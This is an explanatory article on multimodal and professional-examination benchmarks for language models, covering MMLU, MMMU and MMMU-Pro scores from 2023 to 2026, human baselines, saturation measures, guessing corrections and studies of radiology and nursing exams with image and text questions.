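# Multimodal and professional-examination benchmarks for language models: why they have been harder, and how soon they might be solved

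## What these tests are and what it means to solve one

A multimodal benchmark is a set of test questions that give part of the information as a picture, a recording or a video instead of text. One question might show a chest X-ray and ask for the diagnosis; another might show a circuit diagram and ask for the current through one resistor. Language models passed many written professional exams before they could do well on questions like these. Researchers study why the pictures made questions harder and how soon models will close whatever gap remains.

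A multimodal model is a language model that takes images, audio or video as input as well as text. A language model takes in each short piece of text as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, so an image must also be converted into vectors. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual design, which has three parts: a vision encoder that turns the image into a sequence of vectors, a projector that converts those vectors into the language model's format, and the language model, which processes them together with the words of the question. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder in Google's Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and computes a vector for each. The model then averages neighbouring vectors until 256 remain, one for every square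 of 56 by 56 pixels. The language model receives only these 256 vectors, and Google acknowledges in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) that the fixed resolution can make small objects disappear and text unreadable. The 12-billion-parameter version of the later Gemma 4 departs from this design and has no separate vision encoder, according to *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?* (2026).

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, an early and influential benchmark of professional knowledge. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so the chance level (the expected score from random guessing) is 25%, and a model that scores 27% has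 shown almost no knowledge of the subjects.

A human baseline is the score people get on the same test, and MMLU has two, 55 points apart. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, got 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would get about 89.8%, though no panel of experts sat the test. They based the estimate on the 95th percentile of real candidates in the exams behind the questions (around 87% for the US medical licensing exams) and made an educated guess where they had no such figure. A model that scores 60% is far above the first baseline but far below the second. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, therefore asks developers to state how many people took the human test, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them.

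Scores also depend on the harness, meaning the prompts, tools and settings used to run the benchmark. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored about 37.7% on MMLU when the prompt contained only the question, and 43.9% when five other questions with their answers came first. Another model, UnifiedQA, lost several percentage points of accuracy when Hendrycks and colleagues left out a single marker at the end of the input. Differences in harness alone may explain a gap of two or three points between scores from different laboratories.

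A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the attainable maximum that the test no longer separates them. Researchers have no agreed way to measure this. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an index that compares the best model with the fifth best. The difference between their scores is divided by its standard error, which is roughly the difference that luck in the choice of questions would produce, to give a ratio R. The index is exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the top five models are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are clearly apart. On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 90% and 88% give an index of about 0.82, while 90% and 80% give about 0.02.

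By this measure, nearly half of 60 benchmarks were saturated, all of them text-only. That result depends on how the formula counts questions. To keep very large tests from dominating, it treats a test of 10,000 questions as if it had 100. With the full count, the index for scores of 90% and 88% drops to practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues used full counts across their data, the ranking of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but fewer than one in five stayed in the same saturation category, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Two of their distinctions are more reliable than the overall share of saturated benchmarks. First, a test can still separate models that have passed the human baseline, so human-level scores do not imply saturation. Second, when the top models are tied well below the ceiling, they call this stagnation rather than saturation, and a new kind of model may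 end it.

### Two sources of difficulty

An exam question can be hard because of the expertise it requires or because of its medium. The table below gives an example of each combination. Both text questions come from MMLU, and the surgical one is shortened. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj, 2025) uses the cat question as an example of early image tests. The scan question was invented to match the surgical one.

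| | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? | Is there a cat in this image? |
| Expert | A surgeon removes a patient's thyroid and ties off several vessels on the left side of the neck. Afterwards the patient's blood calcium is low. Damage to which vessel explains this? | This scan shows the blood vessels in a patient's neck after thyroid surgery. Which artery did the surgeon tie off? |

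Tests of image reading have moved down the right-hand column. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj date the era of plain recognition to about 2009–2015, when models had to name what a photograph showed in the leading test, ImageNet. The current generation of tests is in the bottom right cell. It includes MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions with images.

When a question requires both expert knowledge and reading an image, a wrong answer is hard to interpret. On a scan of the neck, the error may come from missing the point where a vessel stops, or from not having the anatomical knowledge to name the artery that should be there. The two skills also interact, since knowing anatomy helps a person decide where on the scan to look. Researchers can separate them only by holding one fixed while they change the other, for example by giving the same problem once as text and once as a picture.

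"Simple" in the table means simple for people. Tasks that are simple for people can be harder for models than expert ones, even in text. GPT-3, for example, scored 47.4% on MMLU's college medicine questions but 29.9% on its elementary mathematics questions. A model that does well on expert images may therefore not have mastered the simple ones.

### How models came to pass written exams

Hendrycks and colleagues kept MMLU to text because models such as GPT-3 could process only text, and they wrote that benchmarks should change once models could handle other inputs. In 2020, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at about chance level. The largest reached 43.9% overall but was still close to chance on professional law. Special training did not help much. RoBERTa, a smaller language model, reached 32.8% on professional law after training on about 2,000 extra law questions, and 36.1% when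 it was also trained on about 1.6 million summaries of court cases. The researchers thought it unclear whether building larger models would be enough to solve the test.

Language models went from near-random answers on professional law questions to passing a simulated bar exam in two and a half years. *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reports that a GPT model scored well above the 25% chance level on the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, though it trailed human candidates by about 17% and did not pass. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam with 298 out of 400, compared with 213 for its predecessor GPT-3.5, and scored 86.4% on MMLU.

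GPT-4 could also take images as input, and OpenAI gave its exam scores with and without them. Three rows of its results:

| Exam | GPT-4 with images | GPT-4 without images |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 | 298 / 400 |
| GRE Quantitative (mathematics for graduate admission) | 163 / 170 | 157 / 170 |
| AMC 12 (school mathematics contest) | 60 / 150 | 48 / 150 |

The bar exam is entirely text, so image input made no difference. Images did help on the GRE. OpenAI converted accuracy to GRE points with a fixed formula (accuracy times 40, plus 130), which implies that the model got 82.5% of questions right with images and 67.5% without. The AMC 12 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the contest has 25 questions worth six points each and the two scores differ by only two questions. On the AMC 10, the version for younger pupils, the model scored lower with images (30 points)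 than without (36). Random guessing among the five options would also average 30 points.

OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 showed similar capabilities on a range of documents, diagrams and screenshots as it did on text. The exam scores are a poor test of that claim. In multiple-choice sections, OpenAI compared a run that included the pictures with one that replaced them with placeholders with meaningless file names. That is a fair comparison, but several of the exams had no pictures in those sections, including a self-assessment test for doctors on which both runs scored 75%. For free-response questions, a person transcribed every image and diagram into words, and OpenAI ran each question once and entered the same score in both the with-image and no-image results. The results show that text exams were largely solved by March 2023, but not how well GPT-4 could read an exam diagram itself.

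The best-known of these results was disputed. OpenAI put GPT-4's bar exam score at around the 90th percentile. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no source for that figure in OpenAI's report and could reproduce it only with charts from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam. Most people who take the February exam have failed the one in July, and they score lower. GPT-4 scored at about the 68th percentile against July candidates and about the 62nd against people taking the exam for the first time. Among those who passed, the people who become lawyers, Martínez estimated the 48th percentile in his abstract and the 45th in his table of results, and only the 15th on the essays. The last two comparisons depend on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution. The researchers who had run the original test rejected his conclusion, according to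 VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

The dispute was mostly about the human baseline. Martínez replicated GPT-4's multiple-choice score, though he questioned how the original team had graded the essays. A total score of 298 put the model in the top tenth of a group made up mostly of repeat candidates, but slightly below the middle among qualified lawyers. The score therefore supported the claim that GPT-4 did better than most candidates, but not that it did better than most lawyers.

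### Three meanings of "solved"

People who call a benchmark solved often mean that models now score in the range of human experts. This is the easiest kind of success to announce, but it depends on which experts the models are compared with, as the bar exam dispute shows. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, a few points short of the expert figure of 89.8%, but that figure was partly a guess.

A stricter meaning is that models have reached the ceiling set by label errors, which are wrong or ambiguous entries in the benchmark's answer key. If five answers in a hundred are wrong in the key, a model that gets every question right will score about 95%, and a model could score higher only by repeating the key's mistakes. Points missing above the ceiling therefore don't measure the model's ability. Nobody knows where the ceiling is until someone rechecks the questions. Lacking a better figure, Akhtar and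 colleagues use the highest score any model has reached as a stand-in, but this cannot distinguish a faulty key from questions that all current models fail for the same reason. The ceiling can also be far from the range of expert scores, because experts make mistakes too.

In the most demanding sense, solving an exam means being reliable enough for the work it certifies. No exam measures this directly. Martínez points out that the Uniform Bar Exam does not test the law of any particular American state and that lawyers' daily work is not answering multiple-choice questions. Human candidates also take the exam without books, while a model trained on a vast amount of legal text in effect takes it with the books open. His doubts about the exam extend to human lawyers, but new lawyers have usually also been through law school, so an examiner can assume a good deal about them that the exam does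 not test and that nobody can assume about a model. In the report that gave GPT-4's exam results, OpenAI also warned that the model was not fully reliable, because it invented facts and made reasoning errors.

A model can score in the expert range on an exam and still be unfit for the work. Suppose a radiology exam has 200 questions, each with a chest X-ray, and 20 of the X-rays show a small collapsed lung. Qualified radiologists average 84%, and a model scores 90%. But the model's 20 mistakes include 12 of the collapsed lungs, while the average radiologist's 32 mistakes are spread over the whole exam and include only 2. If these rates carried over to a hospital that sees 50 patients with small collapsed lungs a week, the model would miss 30 of them each week and a radiologist would miss 5.

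The hospital might still use the model if it could tell when the model was unsure and pass those X-rays to a doctor. For that, the model's stated confidence would have to match how often it is right, which an accuracy score does not measure. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points on some subjects.

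## Scores on MMMU and MMMU-Pro, 2023 to 2026

Scores on MMMU, a college-level image benchmark, and its successor, MMMU-Pro, span November 2023 to November 2026, almost the whole period in which leading language models have accepted images as input.

Yue, Ni and colleagues (2023) created MMMU as an equivalent of MMLU that included pictures. More than 50 university students collected about 13,000 questions from college exams, quizzes and textbooks, and the researchers then removed duplicates and the roughly 10% of questions they rated very easy. The remaining 11,550 questions cover 30 subjects, from music to mechanical engineering, and 30 types of image, including charts, maps, medical scans, sheet music and chemical structures. The team left out law because they could not find enough questions with pictures.

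Ninety-four percent of the questions are multiple-choice, usually with four options. Most of the MMMU scores in this section come from a validation set of 900 questions, on which random guessing gets 22.1%. The standard error on a set of that size is about 1.5 points, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

For a human baseline, the researchers recruited 90 final-year college students, three for each subject. Each student answered the 30 validation questions in their own subject, with textbooks but without the internet. The worst experts scored 76.2%, the middle 82.6% and the best 88.6%. Each score combines several students' answers, because no student answered more than 30 of the 900 questions. The three scores appear to come from the weakest, middle and strongest student in each subject.

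If so, the range is weaker evidence of differences in ability than it seems. Three equally good students in a subject, each with an 82.5% chance of getting any question right, would still get different scores on 30 questions by luck. The best of the three would average about 88% and the worst about 76.5%, which is close to the reported figures. Real questions vary in difficulty, which reduces the effect of luck, but 88.6% probably still overstates how well the strongest students would do on a fresh set of questions. The middle figure is a better guide to what a well-prepared student scores.

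### GPT-4V's first score and its errors

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, scored 56.8% on the validation set and 55.7% on the 10,500 test questions. Google's Gemini Ultra scored 59%. The best open models of the time scored about 34% and gained little from the images. BLIP-2, which adds a vision encoder to the language model FLAN-T5, scored 35.4% on the validation set, compared with 32.1% for FLAN-T5 alone, without images.

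GPT-4V's lead was mostly on easier questions. It got 76.1% of the easy ones right, while the open models got 41% at most. It got only 31.2% of the hard ones right, compared with 29.4% for the open model InstructBLIP. It also did far better in the humanities and social sciences (76.3%) than in technology and engineering (41.7%). All the models did badly on geometric shapes, sheet music and chemical structures, and some scored little better than guessing.

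Expert annotators went through 150 of GPT-4V's wrong answers and gave each a root cause. They attributed 35% to perception errors, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. Most of the rest came from misreading the question text or refusing to answer, and a few from errors in the answer key.

The split between perception errors and knowledge errors depends on how the annotators treated borderline cases. In one computer science question, GPT-4V detected the double circles in a diagram but did not interpret them as "accept states", the points at which the machine accepts its input. Yue and colleagues counted errors like this as missing knowledge, although the model had in effect misread the picture. Their perception category contains only elementary mistakes, such as getting the left-to-right order of items wrong. Errors in reading the image therefore made up at least 35% of all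 errors, and perhaps as much as 64%.

### Building MMMU-Pro

Models can answer some MMMU questions without seeing the image. One question shows a cartoon and asks which group most strongly supported the Grange, a 19th-century American farmers' organisation. Llama 3 70B, a model that cannot take images, chose "Western farmers" from general knowledge. Another question asks for the labels of five stages in a figure of a virus infecting a bacterium. The same model replied that it could not see the image, then correctly picked the option that listed the stages in their usual order.

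Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, built a harder version of MMMU in three steps. They first removed questions that models could answer without the images. Four text-only models (Llama 3 70B, Qwen2 72B, Yi-1.5 34B and Mixtral 8×22B) tried each MMMU question ten times, and had to answer even when they replied that they needed the image. The researchers excluded every question that at least three of the four models answered correctly more than five times, then drew 1,800 at random from the rest, 60 per subject.

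Guessing would rarely get a question excluded, because a model that picks among four options at random has only a 2% chance of being right six or more times in ten. But the rule also kept many questions that some models could answer without the image, since a question stayed in the pool even if two of the four models got it right every time. Yue and colleagues found that text-only models could still answer some of the remaining questions, often from hints in the options.

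The second step therefore raised the number of options from four to ten. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, wrote the extra options. Claude 3.5 filtered out irrelevant or illogical ones, and human reviewers checked the rest in two rounds. The reviewers also discarded 70 questions that had little to do with their image, leaving 1,730. Some questions still have fewer than ten options, so random guessing scores 12.8% rather than 10%.

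In the third step, annotators displayed each question on a screen, with varying fonts and backgrounds, and took a photograph or screenshot of it. The model gets only this image, which contains the question, the options and the original picture. MMMU-Pro has 1,730 questions in the standard format and the same 1,730 as photographs or screenshots, for a total of 3,460 items. The official score is the average of the scores on the two halves. The researchers also tested models on the 1,730 questions with their original options, usually four, but only for comparison.

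GPT-4o's scores fell at each stage:

| Version | GPT-4o | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU validation set | 69.1% | 22.1% |
| MMMU-Pro questions, four options | 64.7% | 24.9% |
| MMMU-Pro questions, ten options | 54.0% | 12.8% |
| MMMU-Pro questions, photographed | 49.7% | 12.4% |

GPT-4o's official MMMU-Pro score is 51.9%, about 17 points below its MMMU score. Across all the models tested, the drop ranged from 16.8 to 26.9 points. The first 4.4 points of GPT-4o's drop are hard to interpret because only 577 of the 1,730 questions come from the validation set. The filter may have caused the whole difference, or the other questions may be harder.

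### How much of the drop comes from guessing

With more options, a model's blind guesses succeed less often, so its score falls even if it knows exactly as much as before. A standard correction for guessing shows how large this effect is. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *s* of the questions and guesses at random on the others, where it is right with probability *c*, the chance level. Its accuracy is then

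a = s + (1 − s)c, which rearranges to s = (a − c) / (1 − c).

With four options, GPT-4o's accuracy was 64.7% and the chance level was 24.9%, so s = (0.647 − 0.249) / 0.751 = 0.53. If the model knew the same 53% of answers with ten options and guessed the rest, it would score 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.128, or 59.0%, but it scored 54.0%. Of the 10.7 points it lost, about 5.7 came from worse guessing odds and about 5 presumably came from wrong options that were more tempting than the original ones.

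The same calculation for two other models gives a different balance:

| Model | Four options | Ten options | Lost to guessing odds | Lost to other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 55.0% | 5.8 points | 2.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 54.0% | 5.7 points | 5.0 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 39.9% | 7.2 points | 8.2 points |

One question shows how adding options can remove a lucky correct answer. It asks for the minimum diameter of a copper bar needed to withstand a given twisting force, and the original options were 35.7, 45.7 and 55.7 mm. GPT-4o miscalculated but still chose the correct answer, 35.7 mm. When given nine options, it calculated 55.68 mm and chose 55.7 mm.

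The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly, but a model can often rule out some of the options. If it eliminates half of them, it will be right half the time with four options and a fifth of the time with ten, a much bigger fall than the correction allows for. The 5 points that GPT-4o appeared to lose to other causes therefore include some loss from guessing, and are best treated as an upper estimate of the effect of harder options.

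### Photographed questions and written reasoning

Photographing the questions lowered GPT-4o's score by another 4.3 points and that of LLaVA-OneVision-72B, an open model, by 14. To test whether the models were misreading the photographed text, Yue and colleagues asked each one to transcribe the question and options, then measured accuracy by how many characters would have to change to recover the original text. GPT-4o's transcriptions were 92.3% accurate.

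The researchers also tried prompting models to write out the question before solving it. GPT-4o scored 49.7% with this prompt and 49.4% without it, and across 13 models the effect ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 3.2. Accurate transcription did not guarantee a good score either. LLaVA-OneVision-72B transcribed text almost as accurately as GPT-4o mini (87.8% against 89.6%) but answered only 24.0% of the photographed questions correctly, compared with 35.2% for GPT-4o mini.

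An accounting question illustrates what went wrong instead. The task is to find the missing value for one company in a table of owners' equity. The company started with $63,180, lost $12,000 and paid out $51,180. When GPT-4o got the question as text with a separate picture, it worked out that the closing balance was $0. When it got the photograph, it copied those three figures correctly but took the investments, rather than the closing balance, to be the missing value, and answered $40,000.

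Written reasoning made a larger difference than transcription. The researchers compared a prompt that asked only for the letter of the answer with one that asked the model to think step by step. These are the results on the photographed questions:

| Discipline | GPT-4o, letter only | GPT-4o, with reasoning | Change for GPT-4o | Change for LLaVA-OneVision-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 42.8% | 57.5% | +14.7 | +4.8 |
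| Technology and engineering | 23.2% | 37.7% | +14.5 | +2.3 |
| Science | 38.5% | 46.7% | +8.2 | +1.3 |
| Health and medicine | 44.3% | 49.7% | +5.3 | −1.6 |
| Humanities and social science | 57.9% | 60.1% | +2.2 | −4.5 |
| Art and design | 61.6% | 63.1% | +1.6 | −17.1 |

GPT-4o gained most from writing out its reasoning in business and engineering, where many questions require a calculation. In those subjects, a good part of the difficulty was in working out the answer after taking in the picture. It gained little in art and design, where questions are more often about recognising a style or technique. LLaVA-OneVision-72B did much worse in art when it wrote out its reasoning. Yue and colleagues think some weaker models struggle to follow the instruction to reason or to keep to the required answer format.

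GPT-4o's mistakes on the photographed questions also suggest difficulty with reasoning. The researchers examined 60 errors and attributed 46% to reasoning, compared with 26% in the earlier sample from GPT-4V. That gap is too large to be mainly due to chance in sampling, but the two samples differ in model, questions and format. The newer model may have improved at perception, or the filter may have removed questions that needed little reasoning.

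### The human range on MMMU-Pro

No group of people has taken MMMU-Pro. Yue and colleagues estimated that experts would score between 73.0% and 85.4%, with a middle estimate of 80.8%, by reusing the answers of the 90 students who took MMMU. Those answers cover only the 577 questions that the two benchmarks share, a third of MMMU-Pro.

The students had been asked to write out their working, and the researchers assumed that any answer with working would be the same with ten options. They treated answers without working as guesses and recalculated the odds of guessing correctly. Their formula for this step wrongly uses the share of answers without working as the probability of a correct guess, but using the chance level instead would change the results by less than a point. They assumed no drop in scores on the photographed half, on the grounds that people combine text and pictures without effort.

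These assumptions probably make the human range too high. The estimate accounts for worse guessing odds but not for more tempting wrong options, which may have lowered GPT-4o's score by up to 5 points. A student who made a calculation error might find the resulting wrong number among ten options. With fewer options, the number might have been missing, which would have prompted the student to check the work. If the human range is too high, models passed the experts somewhat earlier than the comparison suggests.

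The estimate is almost useless for single subjects. The range for clinical medicine, based on 18 questions, is 50.0% to 83.3%. The students were also final-year undergraduates, so even a precise figure would not be a baseline for doctors.

### The best scores over time

Since 2024, several organisations have published MMMU-Pro scores measured under different conditions. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran nearly a hundred models on the 1,730 questions with one prompt and the original four options, according to its *MMMU Pro* (2026). Artificial Analysis, another testing company, publishes its results in *MMMU-Pro Benchmark*, which does not give the prompt or the number of options. Developers also report their own figures, which websites such as AI Stats and LLM Reference collect.

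The table shows the best scores and a few others for comparing the series. Each date is the model's release date, except for GPT-4V, Gemini 3.5 Flash and the last two rows, where it is the date of the score.

| Date | Model | MMMU | MMMU-Pro with four options, run by Vals AI | MMMU-Pro, other figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4V | 56.8% | – | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.0% (August version) | 51.9%, Yue and colleagues |
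| Dec 2024 | o1 | – | 77.4% | – |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 81.3% | – |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | 84.2% | 81.5% | – |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1 | 85.4% | 83.2% | – |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | – | 87.5% | – |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 88.2% | 80.5%, Google |
| Apr 2026 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 86% | 84.2% | – |
| Jun 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | – | 88.3% | 83.6%, Google |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | – | 89.3% | – |
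| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | – | 89.9% | – |
| Sep 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 90.6% | – |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 89%, Artificial Analysis |
| Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 89%, Artificial Analysis |

The Vals AI column is the best guide to the pace of progress, because the test conditions stayed nearly the same. Scores rose by 13 points in the four months between the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (a model trained to write out long intermediate reasoning before it answers). They rose by another 10 points by November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, but by only 3 in the ten months after that. The slowdown looks milder when measured by wrong answers, whose share fell by a quarter in those ten months, from 12.5% to 9.4%. Some of the answers still marked wrong may reflect errors in the answer key.

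Yue and colleagues put the range of human scores with four options at 75.4% to 88.6%, with a middle value of 82.1%. In the Vals AI series, o1 passed the bottom of this range at the end of 2024, GPT-5.1 passed the middle value in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 passed the top in June 2026.

By September 2026 the test no longer separated the leading models. In Vals AI's results, the top five models were within 1.7 points of each other, and Vals AI puts the standard deviation of its scores at about one point. It has since archived the benchmark as saturated and stopped running it on new models. On Artificial Analysis' page, as of 28 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon scores 88%, one point behind the two leaders.

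### Why the same model has different scores

Google reports 80.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Vals AI reports 88.2%. Their figures for Gemini 3.5 Flash are 83.6% and 88.3%. LLM Stats, another site that lists scores, has OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 81.2%, while Vals AI has it at 87.5%. These gaps of five to eight points are larger than the total gain in the Vals AI series between November 2025 and September 2026.

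The gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro probably has more to do with the number of options than with Vals AI's instruction to think step by step, which LLM Reference gives as the reason. Google ran the model with its reasoning set to "high", so it was already thinking at length without that instruction. By the guessing correction, a model that scores 88.2% with four options should score 86.3% with ten, which accounts for about 2 of the 7.7 points. More tempting options would lower the score further, and so would the photographed questions, if Google followed the official method and averaged both halves of the test.

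The choice of figure changes how the model compares with people. On Vals AI's version, Gemini 3.1 Pro is almost at the top of the estimated human range (88.2% against 88.6%). If Google used the official version, the model is just below the middle by Google's figure (80.5% against 80.8%). A comparison with experts is fair only if the human estimate is for the same number of answer options.

Tools, such as those for enlarging part of an image or running code, can also raise a score. Both of Google's figures are for models without tools. The amount of reasoning also varies between reported scores. In Vals AI's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 75.1% with extended reasoning and 71.5% without. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6.2 Astra at its "max" setting but the two Gemini 4 models at "medium", so their nearly equal scores come from different levels of reasoning effort.

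A harness can also fail outright. Vals AI gives Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus 22.8%, below the 24.9% expected from random guessing, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 Flash scores 81.9%. Grok 4.5 scores 61.8%, 21 points below the older Grok 4.3. The models are probably better at the questions than these low scores suggest. Vals AI limits the length of each response and takes the answer from its last line, so a model that runs out of space or uses an unexpected format gets no credit for what it worked out. The method seems sound for most models, as its 64.0% for GPT-4o is within a point of the 64.7% that Yue and colleagues measured with four options.

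Scores above 90% need particular care. Vals AI's 90.6% for Claude Fable 5.1 is for the four-option version, which does not count towards the official MMMU-Pro score. With ten options, the lower chance of guessing correctly would alone reduce the score to about 89.1%, and harder options would probably lower it further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced that model in September 2026, reports no MMMU or MMMU-Pro scores to check such claims against. Google DeepMind also leaves both tests out of its table for Gemini 4, but includes two other image tests on which Gemini 4 Carbon scores lower, Chartography (72.5%) and Blueprint-Bench 2 (58.6%).

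An average over 30 types of image can also hide a serious weakness on one of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, scored 88.8% on Vals AI's version of MMMU-Pro. But OpenAI reports that it scored 0.19 on a test of transcribing sheet music for string quartets, where 1 is a perfect copy. Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.84 on the same test.

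## Image questions and text questions in real professional exams

Researchers have also given multimodal models real licensing and specialist exams that human candidates have sat. Unlike MMMU, these exams are written to decide who is competent in a profession. Many of them mix questions with and without images, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on the two kinds within one study.

Nearly all of these studies come from medicine, and most of those from radiology. Comparable figures for engineering, architecture, accounting or finance exams are hard to find, and MMMU remains the main evidence for those fields. Some of them may be harder for models than medicine, since GPT-4o did worse on MMMU-Pro's engineering questions than on its medical ones.

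### Text and image questions in the same paper

The American College of Radiology sets an in-training exam for doctors specialising in radiology. *Comparative Performance of Seven Mainstream Large Language Models* (Huang, Samvelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five multimodal models, including Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT-5.1, on the 2022 exam. The models scored between 88% and 95% on the 42 text questions, but between 47% and 64% on the 64 image questions. The average gap was 37 percentage points, and the smallest, ChatGPT-5.1's, was 30.

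The five models scored between 65% and 76% on the whole exam. All of them beat the average scores of doctors in their second year after medical school (52.8%) and third year (61.9%), which come from an earlier study that Huang and colleagues cite. Those averages also cover the whole exam, so they don't show whether the doctors or the models were better at reading the images. In that earlier study, GPT-4 scored 80.0% on text questions and 45.4% on image questions. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the newer models, scored 95.2% and 64.1%. Both scores were much higher, but the gap between them had shrunk only from 35 points to 31.

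Models may have seen the 2022 paper in training, so new questions are a useful check. *Enhancing medical education with AI* (Bakhsh and Ageely, 2026) tested seven models on 120 new questions that two radiology professors wrote in the style of a Saudi university's fourth-year exams. The models averaged 95.2% on the 60 text questions and 64.5% on the 60 image questions. Because the questions were new, memorised answers are unlikely to explain the 31-point gap.

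The evidence on images is less direct for the Chinese national nursing exam, because only six of the 240 questions in the 2025 exam included an image. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the performance of DeepSeek-V3, Doubao, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and iFLYTEK Spark*, therefore added 80 image questions that a publisher of official preparation materials had written to imitate the exam. The four Chinese models scored between 92% and 95% on the exam's text questions. On the imitation image questions, Doubao and ERNIE scored 48% and iFLYTEK Spark scored 61%, while DeepSeek-V3 could not process images. The imitation questions may have been harder than real ones, which were too few for the researchers to make a comparison.

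Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found smaller gaps between text and image questions. They collected 298 radiology questions, 160 from Chinese professional exams and the rest from public English-language sources, such as the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s image quiz. Gemini 3 Pro scored 98.0% on text questions and 85.9% on image questions, and GPT-5.2 scored 91.0% and 71.7%. Two radiologists read the models' explanations of the image questions. All five models named the type of scan and the part of the body almost without error. Finding the abnormality was harder, and even Gemini 3 Pro identified it in 88.4% of its answers.

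| Study | Source of the questions | Text questions | Image questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | US radiology in-training exam, 2022 | 88–95% (42 questions) | 47–64% (64 questions) |
| Bakhsh and Ageely | New questions in the style of a Saudi medical school | 92–98% (60 questions) | 57–75% (60 questions) |
| Yang and colleagues | Chinese nursing exam, 2025, with imitation image questions | 92–95% (240 questions) | 48–61% (80 questions) |
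| Liu and colleagues | Chinese professional exams and public quizzes | 85–98% (100 questions) | 64–86% (198 questions) |

The gap between image and text questions depends heavily on the test. Gemini 3 Pro had a gap of 31 points on the American exam but 12 points on the questions that Liu and colleagues collected. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for its two image scores do not overlap (52% to 75% and 80% to 90%). The American pictures may have been harder. The models were also prompted differently. Huang and colleagues told each model to pretend to be a trainee and said that a series of questions would follow, while Liu and colleagues started a new conversation for every question.

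Text and image questions also differ in subject and in the type of ability they test. In the American paper, seven of the nine physics questions were text-only, but only one of the ten on the urinary and reproductive organs was. In Bakhsh and Ageely's set, two thirds of the image questions tested skills rather than knowledge, compared with about half of the text questions. A model that is weaker at skills questions would do worse on the image questions even if it read every picture perfectly. Students might also do worse on them, but Bakhsh and Ageely had no human comparison group.

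The image scores can also overstate how well models interpret images if, as on MMMU, models answer some image questions correctly from the text alone. Bakhsh and Ageely report that DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 40 of the 60 image questions correctly, as many as ChatGPT-4o. Yang and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3 as a text-only model, and Huang and colleagues classify the later V3.2 the same way. If V3.1 could not process images either, it answered two thirds of the image questions correctly without them, and ChatGPT-4o could have done the same. Bakhsh and Ageely acknowledge that they cannot tell, because they never ran the image questions without the images.

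### The Japanese radiology board exam

A group of radiologists in Tokyo has made that comparison since 2024, using the Japan Diagnostic Radiology Board Examination, which requires at least five years of radiology training. Nearly every question comes with images, mostly CT, MRI or nuclear medicine scans, and has five options. About one question in ten has two correct options, and candidates must choose both, so random guessing would score about 19%.

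The researchers gave the models each question once with its images and once without. For the second run, they wrote in the prompt that there were no images and that the model had to answer anyway. The Japan Radiological Society does not publish the correct answers, so at least three certified radiologists worked out the answers together and dropped any question on which they could not agree.

In *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo*, Hirano, Hanaoka and colleagues (2024) tested both models on 139 questions from the 2021 and 2023 exams. GPT-4 Turbo with Vision got 62 right with the images (45%), and the text-only GPT-4 Turbo got 57 right without them (41%).

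The researchers used McNemar's test to judge whether the images had made a difference. The test counts only the questions that one run got right and the other got wrong. Of these 27 questions, the run with images got 16 right and the run without images got 11 right. If the images had no effect, each run would be equally likely to be the correct one on each question, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 11 would occur 44% of the time (P = 0.44). Researchers usually call a difference significant only if this probability is below 5%.

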